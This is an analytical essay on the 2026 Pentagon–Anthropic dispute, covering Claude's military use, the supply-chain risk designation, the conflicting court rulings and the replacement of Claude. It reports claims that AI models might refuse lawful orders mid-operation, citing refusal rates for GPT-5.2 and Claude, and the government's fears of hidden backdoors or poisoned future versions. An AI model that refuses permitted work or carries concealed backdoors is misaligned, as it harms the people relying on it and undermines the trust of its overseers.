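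Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then could change the answer after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most. Training should therefore help, but a short introductory course might increase overreliance. CSIS estimates that Maven had about 80,000 users by 2026, up from 20,000 in May 2025, so most were probably fairly new to it.

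Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, thinks it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". By that standard the Pentagon has done poorly in public. The military had evidence of what happened almost immediately, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), but Cooper has gone no further than testifying that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel money until he releases them. Some details of targeting can legitimately be kept secret, but if Bloomberg's report is right that the delay is timed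 to an election, secrecy doesn't explain it.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes a pause, an independent audit and a public account after any strike that causes grave civilian harm. A complete pause during a war would be dangerous, and an enemy could exploit it by faking an atrocity. A narrower pause that covered only fixed sites whose records nobody has checked recently might be workable. Unlike either of Anthropic's limits, it would address the kind of error that led to the Minab strike. The rule would have to come from the Pentagon or Congress, since no vendor could see when to apply it.

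### Whether speed won the war

The war is also a test of Hegseth's belief that "Speed Wins", and so far the results don't support it. Maven worked as intended and helped the military strike targets faster than ever, including Iran's supreme leader on the first day. By July, according to Axios, Cooper was telling the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. But the larger number of strikes did not make Iran give in, and in late November it was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

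Iran is only a partial guide to a war with China. The PLA could hit American ships and bases from a great distance, so finding its launchers a few minutes earlier might decide a battle. American intelligence on China is also probably more up to date. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, and had not treated Iran's navy as a top priority. Records of Chinese bases may therefore contain fewer schools that analysts have forgotten to relabel. But a mistake in China could have worse consequences. After the embassy bombing in 1999, when the two countries were not at war, crowds in Beijing attacked the American embassy with stones.

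## The supply-chain risk designation in court

On March 3, 2026, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, while American forces were still using it in the war with Iran. Anthropic sued in two courts six days later. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington found that the government had lawfully excluded Claude as a risky product. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from another company, but they disagreed about what else it may do to a supplier it says it cannot trust.

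### The February 27 directives

The government first acted on social media, where Trump told every federal agency at 3:47 p.m. on February 27 to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

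A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban would stop a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, until the department could move to "a better and more patriotic service".

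The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to contractors, and argued that he could not have meant what he wrote. But he never withdrew the order, and at a hearing in March his department's lawyer would not agree to an injunction against it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and several law firms suggested that defense contractors reconsider their dealings with the company.

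### Two statutes and two courts

The formal designation rested on two laws. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from a 2010 debate in which Congress worried that a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage such a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it in order to spy on or disrupt it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions attributed the danger to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

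The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives a similar power to the heads of federal agencies. Its definition of supply-chain risk, as set out in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), is broader than the first law's. It covers the risk of "any person" extracting data or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a product's design or operation.

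Both definitions clearly cover a foreign manufacturer hiding code in a router to copy military messages. An American company that openly sells a program designed to refuse certain tasks isn't an adversary in any ordinary sense, so § 3252 seems not to apply to it. Whether § 4713 applies depends on the word "manipulate". In everyday speech, the word could describe designing a product to refuse tasks, but it comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that Congress meant another hostile act.

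Both laws require the official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Under § 3252 the secretary must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, but the statute does not require him to warn the supplier. Under § 4713 the supplier gets notice and a chance to respond, although the agency can delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

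There were two cases because Hegseth had issued separate designations under § 3252 and § 4713, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its brief. A company can challenge a § 3252 designation in an ordinary district court, but only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) can hear a challenge to a § 4713 designation. A victory in one court would therefore leave the other designation standing.

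Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls § 4713 "rarely used". *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the government more often gives the supply-chain risk label to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. Anthropic, by contrast, had cut off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and the Pentagon had cleared it for top secret work.

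### The Michael memorandum

The government's stated reasons came almost entirely from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic for months. He dated it March 2, the Monday after the posts. The Pentagon's regulations assign this kind of risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael later said that his office had taken over such assessments for AI.

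His first argument was technical. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation if the company thought the military had crossed its red lines. The model might also "drift" as the company added new data. He argued that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

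The rest of the memorandum is about Anthropic's conduct. Michael wrote that the risk grew when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and grew again when it asked for "an approval role" in operations. He accused Anthropic of then using the talks for its own public relations and behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also wrote that its leaders had questioned how the military used Claude during active operations, apparently a reference to the Venezuela raid. Michael concluded that a manageable business negotiation had become "an unacceptable national security threat".

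If the technical argument were correct, it would easily justify keeping Claude off military networks. The complaints about conduct mostly describe a difficult supplier. Talking to reporters makes a company annoying to negotiate with, but it does not make its software work worse. Michael also did not discuss milder measures, such as extra testing or ending the contract.

The government later changed its account of the danger. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer, the government's lawyers wrote that Anthropic's access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They now feared that the company might secretly "poison" a future version.

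### Judge Lin's rulings

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's orders and the § 3252 designation. Her preliminary injunction restored the situation that had existed before the posts, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching vendors by lawful means. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She ruled without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered.

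Michael's technical argument did badly in her court. Anthropic's chief science officer and the head of its government business had sworn that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself. The Pentagon decides when to install a replacement, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests done beforehand. The government offered no evidence against any of this. It had audited Anthropic's technology for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any.

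The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Judge Lin wrote that the only remaining factor unique to Anthropic was "trust." The government cited an email from Michael to show that trust had broken down in the negotiations. She pointed out that in the email he was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and said nothing about the Pentagon's trust in Anthropic.

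She held that distrust of this kind did not satisfy § 3252, because the statute is about covert acts and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She reasoned that a technology supplier does not become an adversary whenever it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". Otherwise, the secretary could exclude any supplier he found arrogant, and the word "necessary" in the statute would mean nothing.

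Hegseth had also skipped some required steps. He sent six identical notices to congressional committees, none of which discussed the milder measures he was supposed to have considered. The government called such errors harmless, but the judge thought Hegseth might have decided differently with better information.

On the First Amendment claim, Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions and, if so, whether the government would have done the same without it. She relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had condemned the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had counted its public statements as evidence of risk. Both restrictions had been in place for two years while government customers praised Claude. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

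One part of Lin's reasoning is less convincing. The government had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company punishment. But Hegseth had threatened to designate Anthropic only if it refused "all lawful uses". If Amodei had accepted the terms, the Pentagon would very likely have dropped the threat, whatever its lawyers argued later.

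The breadth of the directives is better evidence of retaliation. Fear of sabotage on military networks does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defense contractor could not use it for unrelated work. Courts usually give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer, but Lin thought these measures went far beyond choosing a supplier. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not say yes or no.

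Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting before it told the company what the evidence was. Anthropic saw the Michael memorandum only after it had sued. With notice, it could have explained that it had no access to deployed models. She relied partly on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The appeals court held that, without a specific and urgent reason to act first, the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. An American supplier should be entitled to at least the same protections.

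Finally, Lin concluded that national security was a pretext. Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential, and Michael was still trying to close a deal two days after calling the company a threat. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model used to find security flaws, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Officials do not usually ask a company they suspect of sabotage to help secure critical software. They might if no other product were as good, but the government submitted no evidence to explain its behavior.

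The government won on a few points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not argued it adequately, and she dismissed claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his directive.

### The D.C. Circuit's refusal of a stay

On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case. According to MeriTalk, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. Contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defense contracts, even though Lin had blocked the other designation two weeks before.

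A ruling on a stay depends mostly on who would suffer more from waiting, and the judges agreed to hear the case quickly. But their order also hinted at the result. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the "impetus for the determination" was Anthropic's refusal, which left little room to argue that the company's speech was the cause. At oral argument on May 19, Judges Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

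### Judge Katsas on unpredictable models

On September 25 the panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. They held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered by § 4713.

Katsas worried about a different danger from the one Lin had rejected. It comes from how Anthropic trains Claude, so it could occur without anyone at the company accessing a military network. Anthropic prevents the model outright from doing some things, such as making biological weapons. It also trains Claude on a "constitution", a set of general principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei has said that this gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Katsas could reasonably wonder what the model would do with an order that the contract allowed but its training discouraged.

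As evidence, the D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The court also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon uncertain that the model would "perform as needed and intended". Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

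This argument is stronger than Michael's warning about backdoors because trained refusals exist and a vendor cannot fully predict them. It is also consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, since such a model would keep whatever behavior it had when it was deployed.

But the evidence is thin. The only refusal Lin described in detail was the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which involved the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. The dispute about an operation appears to be the one over the Venezuela raid, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

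The reasoning also applies to other vendors. When FitzGerald and colleagues put soldiers' questions to public models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused about twice as many as Claude 4.5 Opus. OpenAI says that under its Pentagon deal it kept control of the safety software, which could block a lawful request. If Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" clause on February 27, Claude would still have refused the same prompts the next day.

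The Pentagon can respond that a vendor that accepts every lawful use has promised to treat a refusal as a defect and will presumably help remove it. Anthropic, by contrast, might regard some refusals as the model working properly. That difference is a sensible reason to prefer other vendors, but it falls well short of sabotage.

### Deference to the secretary

Much of the disagreement is about how closely judges should examine a military prediction. A court reviewing an official's decision usually asks whether the official had adequate reasons, even if the judge would have decided differently. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Katsas held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job.

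Judges have good reasons for restraint here. They cannot test Claude in a military exercise, and they may not know which operations depend on it. If a judge forced the Pentagon to keep a product that then failed in combat, soldiers could die, and voters could not remove the judge.

Lin also accepted that she owed the government deference, but she thought it had limits because the Supreme Court has said that national security does not excuse judges from protecting constitutional rights. The Supreme Court also said, in a 2019 case about the census, that judges need not accept contrived explanations from an agency. Even with "maximum deference", Lin could find no reason to suspect that Anthropic would commit sabotage.

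Deference makes the most sense when an official knows more than the judge. Michael knew far more than Lin about missile defense, but his memorandum was wrong about how Anthropic deploys its models, and the government stopped defending that part. He also wrote it one business day after his superior announced the result. Katsas's concern about refusals deserves more deference, since how a tool will behave in battle is a military question. But the Pentagon would have a stronger case if it could show that its own tests of Claude Gov had found the problem.

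### Speech and notice on appeal

Katsas agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he did not think the advocacy had caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his reasoning, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay urging safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating, acting only after he refused the contract term. Katsas acknowledged "various pungent statements" in Hegseth's post but thought the post was mainly about the contract.

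These facts show that the Pentagon could tolerate Amodei's general opinions. They are less helpful for explaining the last few days of February, because his February 26 statement was both a refusal and a public criticism. Hegseth reacted within about a day, and the timing fits either motive.

Katsas also rejected the due-process claim. In his view, the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest it. Anthropic asked the department to reconsider and received its decision in early June. His view is hard to reconcile with the Hesai ruling unless the Pentagon had an urgent reason to act before hearing from the company. The war with Iran, which had started three days before the formal determination, might have been such a reason. But the department kept using Claude in that war, so it can't have thought every day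 of delay was dangerous.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, would have ruled for Anthropic. Reason reports that she found that the statute did not authorize the action against the company, so she did not reach the First Amendment question.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse instead reports that Henderson argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk. That sentence is almost certainly missing a "not". If Henderson had thought that Anthropic met the definition, she would have agreed with the majority on that point and had no obvious reason to leave the constitutional claims undecided.

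A practical advantage of her approach is that a court has only to decide what Congress meant by words such as "manipulate", not what Hegseth was thinking or how reliable Claude would be in a war. Interpreting statutes is ordinary work for judges, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to use their own judgement about what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. He has a good case, given the words that appear alongside "manipulate" in the definition. The best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, although the older law said "an adversary". Legislators who wanted to cover only enemies could have copied the earlier wording.

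### When distrust becomes punishment

The two rulings can both stand for now, because they concern different laws and partly different actions.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | § 3252: risk from "an adversary" | § 4713: risk from "any person" |
| Actions reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's orders and the § 3252 designation | Exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
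| Danger considered | Anthropic secretly sabotages its model | Claude's built-in limits stop it during an operation |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Due before the government acted | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Katsas plainly agreed. At the other extreme, nobody defended Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The legal dispute is mainly about whether the Pentagon may order its contractors not to use Claude in military work and officially call Anthropic a security risk.

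The Pentagon needed a way to restrict its contractors' use of Claude, because letting its own agreement with Anthropic expire would have left Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. Lin answered that the Michael memorandum never raised this problem and that ordinary purchasing rules can restrict subcontractors. But the rule she gave as an example fits poorly, because it covers companies that the government has suspended or debarred, or is moving to debar, and it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products. The Pentagon could more simply have told Palantir to supply a different model, which would have removed Claude from the system without declaring anyone a security risk.

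The label matters because of its effect on other vendors. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Another vendor could accept losing one contract over a disagreement about surveillance, but few would risk an official finding that drives away their other customers.

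A fair way to tell distrust from punishment is to compare the measure with the danger. If the Pentagon fears that a model will refuse an order in battle, it has good reason to remove the model from the systems that commanders use. It has no reason to stop a contractor from preparing a tax return with the same model, and it should be just as worried about other models that refuse orders. On this test, the February 27 directives were punishment. The exclusion under § 4713 is a closer case because it covers the right systems. But the Pentagon has signed agreements with vendors whose models raise the same worry, which suggests that it objected to Anthropic's position at least as much as to Claude's behavior.

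### Supporters of each side

The government had one outside supporter in the D.C. Circuit, while fifteen groups of companies, advocates, scholars and former officials filed briefs for Anthropic. In a statement on Lin's August ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who wrote the brief supporting the government, agreed with her that national security cannot become "a phrase that ends judicial review". He also accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thinks she overlooked what the Pentagon must be able to demand from the supplier of a "mission-critical" system.

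His concern about operational uncertainty is a good reason to end the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic. It is a much weaker reason for the supply-chain risk designation, because the uncertainty ends once the military stops relying on Claude.

Many of Anthropic's supporters had run parts of the national security system, including former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, former civilian heads of the armed services, retired senior officers and former senior national security officials. They had depended on military suppliers and knew how much trouble a supplier can cause, so the Pentagon can't easily dismiss the opposition to the designation as the technology industry defending one of its own companies.

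The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that joined a brief for Anthropic, calls the September ruling troubling. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their legal position. Technology companies have an interest in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable. Much commercial software contains limits chosen by its maker, such as one that stops a drone from flying near an airport. After this ruling, a contractor can't be sure when an openly stated limit will count as a threat to national security.

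### The petition for rehearing and the other appeal

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts deny most such petitions. But this petition is stronger than most because the panel was divided and the case raises an unsettled question about a rarely used statute.

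It is unclear whether the government has appealed Lin's August judgment, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that it was expected to. The government had appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, without asking for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Unless a higher court intervenes, other federal agencies can use Claude and defense contractors can use it in their private business, and the Pentagon can keep it out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

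## Removing and replacing Claude

The courts left the Pentagon free to keep Claude out of its own systems. Officials and their critics disagree about whether doing so was wise, and both cite competition with China. Officials say that a military with several willing suppliers is stronger than one that depends on Anthropic. Critics say that a country in a race shouldn't give up one of its best models.

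### The 180-day removal order

In March 2026 the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, until about the end of August, to remove Claude from their systems. According to a summary of the D.C. Circuit case, it also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic pointed out to the court that the Pentagon was still requiring it to supply Claude for up to six more months.

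Replacing Claude requires approving the new model for each classified network, testing it on the work Claude was doing and rewriting the instructions that users had adjusted to suit Claude. For instance, an office that used Claude to turn intelligence reports into tables might find that ChatGPT arranges the columns differently and that the next program in the chain can't read the tables.

Military users complained early on that dropping Claude was not so easy, according to a March 19 Reuters story that Toh and Mullins cite. In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

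Three months later, the DOD had nearly finished replacing Claude. Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models, and that everything in Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved "months ago". He expected to move the rest by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The Pentagon then told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven Smart System, and the BBC published the statement on October 5. iNews24, a South Korean news site that summarized the BBC's story, said the removal was about two months late because so many systems contained Claude. Michael's dates suggest a delay closer to one month. Either delay would be short for a change of this size during a war. Removing Claude turned out to be easier than military leaders had feared in March,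 when Ma described their "whoa moment".

### The Air Force letter to contractors

Contractors had a harder time, partly because the government kept changing what it wanted from them. In mid-July the Air Force sent a letter telling many of the largest ones to remove Anthropic's products by September 1 from all the software they used for weapons and control systems. They had about six weeks to do this, although the Pentagon had allowed itself 180 days. Companies that didn't comply would put all their Pentagon business at risk. ChinaTechNews reports that within a month the same companies learned they could disregard the letter for now.

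An order like this is fairly easy to follow when a product uses Claude while it runs, but much harder when someone used Claude to help make the product. Suppose an engineer asked Claude in 2025 to write 200 lines of code for a radar display. The finished radar contains no Anthropic product and never contacts the company, but federal rules apply this kind of ban to anything a contractor uses to perform the contract. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade groups filed in April, describes "a compliance crisis" among companies whose products include work that Claude helped with.

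To remove code that Claude wrote, a company would first have to find it, and many companies probably keep no record of which lines a model wrote. The company would then have to write new code and test the radar again. If the Pentagon fears that Claude hid a flaw in the display, testing the existing code would address that fear more directly than finding out who wrote it.

Within days of the ban, and without waiting for guidance, ten smaller defense companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defense work and were looking for a substitute, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. A start-up that depends on one or two large military contracts can't risk interpreting an unclear order leniently, so the ban probably had a wider effect than its legal text required.

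### Why the National Security Agency kept Mythos

The government made its most important known exception for the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon. The NSA was using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Senior NSA officials argued that without it, finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder. The government was also testing whether Mythos could help it break into highly protected foreign networks. According to ChinaTechNews, a senior official who had recently left said that ending this work would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

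Competition with China gave the government a strong reason to keep working with Anthropic on cybersecurity. Chinese hackers had already broken into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in two campaigns, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, and China may be only months away from its own version of Mythos. Whoever finds a software flaw first can repair it or exploit it, so a lead of a few months matters more in cybersecurity than in most military uses of AI.

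In the spring, Michael called Mythos a "national security moment" but maintained that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'* (Jain, 2026). He could defend both positions because a refusal to examine a piece of software would only delay the NSA by a few hours, while a refusal in the middle of an attack could get people killed. The NSA also had fewer alternatives than the rest of the Pentagon, because OpenAI had said that its agreement didn't cover the intelligence agencies. Anthropic's two limits didn't prevent the NSA from using Mythos, since the company's policy already allowed offensive cyber operations.

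But this defense of the exception weakens the case for such a broad ban. If the danger depends on what Claude is used for, the Pentagon could have moved targeting and missile defense to other models and kept using it to translate documents and check code.

It is unclear whether the NSA still uses Mythos. The Pentagon's October statement, read literally, covers the NSA too, but officials may have left out an exception they would rather not discuss.

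### How well the replacements work

Michael says the move away from Anthropic has "been great". At the September meeting with reporters, he said that Maven users who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them".

This is the most direct public evidence on the replacements, but it is weak. Michael led the negotiations that ended in the ban, has held stock in xAI and cited no test results. He was also comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with the last version of Claude the military had installed, which may have been months old. If so, users were partly noticing improvements common to all models. Still, his claim is plausible. Officials already thought in February that Anthropic's rivals were only slightly behind in government work, and much of that work is summarizing reports and answering questions, which every leading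 model does well.

Toh and Mullins wrote on October 26 that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They are right that outsiders cannot tell. They also say the military is struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, but the reports they cite for that claim are from March, when the removal had barely begun. A proper comparison of Claude and its replacement would have analysts use each model to answer the same set of past intelligence questions, then count the errors and the hours spent.

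One official's complaint suggests that the choice of model may not matter much. The official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes there produces as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. Other programs can't connect to its models, the official can't build agents on it, and it can't access the official's inbox.

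ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on the platform on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), but adding models doesn't remove any of those limits. The complaint may not apply to everyone, since the Navy photographed GenAI.mil trainers in July teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents. If it is even roughly right, though, the Pentagon loses much more by putting good models behind poor software than by choosing ChatGPT over Claude. For someone worried about China's slower but steady adoption of ordinary models, the software is probably more useful to fix.

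### The danger of a single supplier

Michael mainly argues that the Pentagon should never have depended so heavily on Claude. He told reporters that being "solely reliant on one model" was a mistake regardless of any dispute, because "every month this industry changes" and the vendor might have fallen behind its rivals, leaving soldiers with a worse tool.

In February 2026, one company's two objections could cause a crisis because no other frontier model was in regular use on classified networks. With four models there, an officer can try another if one refuses a request. A company's bankruptcy, security breach or bad year also does less harm.

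But this argument supports adding vendors, not removing one. Suppose four companies take turns making the best model, each leading for three months of the year. A military that buys from all four always has the best model available, while a military that excludes one has the second best for three months. The ban causes this gap, though it may be small because rivals usually catch up soon. Having several suppliers also weakens the reason for the ban, because a vendor that might refuse something is much less dangerous when the military has three others.

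The Pentagon's supporters would answer that a company that wants a veto over the use of its product is a bad supplier, whatever its market share. Leigh Ann O'Neill, the chief legal affairs officer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), says that a firm that markets itself as indispensable should not decide when the United States can defend itself with the product. Her complaint is strongest against a sole supplier, because once the Pentagon has other models, Anthropic can decide only what people do with Claude.

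The military's vendors now accept uses that Anthropic would have forbidden. How much the military gains from this depends on whether it wants those uses. Seventeen former national security officials wrote in an October brief that the Pentagon had never explained why it should have the capacity for mass domestic surveillance (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The Pentagon has said that it has no interest in such surveillance. If that is true, it has mostly gained the freedom to change its mind, plus some protection for ordinary work with commercial data. The gain could be larger for autonomous weapons, but not until the models are reliable enough.

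### Whether the ban weakens American AI

Critics think the greater damage is to the industry that the Pentagon relies on. TechNet and the other trade groups warn that technology companies "will rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government is worth the risk. By the end of March, the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under OpenAI's agreement, while Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If a vendor thought that signing a $2 million contract brought a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $3 billion, the expected loss would be $3 million, more than the contract was worth. Vendors hope for much larger contracts later, so this calculation exaggerates the problem for a company like Google, but a small firm with mostly civilian customers might reasonably stay away.

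So far the ban has not stopped the largest vendors from selling to the Pentagon. By May, seven companies had agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work. The ban may have deterred them from asking for limits, which Hegseth would consider a success. It could also make them less candid about their models' flaws. If a developer discovers that its model confuses ambulances with troop carriers, the Pentagon badly needs to know, but a company that saw what happened to Anthropic may hesitate to say that the model shouldn't be used for targeting.

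According to Fortune (2026), more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, warned in a March brief that the blacklisting could damage the entire American AI industry. Their employers stood to win the business Anthropic lost, which makes the warning more credible than one from Anthropic's investors. The seventeen former officials go further, saying the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets any administration punish a company "that falls out of favor". The best-known signers, Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, served Democratic presidents, but a Republican contractor has reason to worry too, since the next administration may dislike a different company.

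The direct claims about China are weaker. The trade groups say the ban will "further embolden China's efforts" to export its own AI. A foreign ministry choosing between Claude and Alibaba's Qwen might well hesitate over a product that Washington calls a security risk, but it might also be reassured that the company had stood up to the US military. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation argued that the government was denying Anthropic the scale it needs to compete globally, according to BCLP, a law firm that wrote a brief for the foundation. That was a serious concern when Hegseth was telling every military contractor to stop all business with Anthropic, but it became less serious in late March, when Judge Lin blocked that order.

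The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank, joined ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, and several other groups and individuals in filing a more cautious brief. The summary in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) argues from the statute, not from competition with China. It says that Congress preferred reducing a risk to banning a supplier, and that the Pentagon must consider milder measures first. FAI supports Anthropic but asks the court to preserve "lawful Pentagon power", arguing that an authority over supply chains lasts only if officials make the findings Congress requires.

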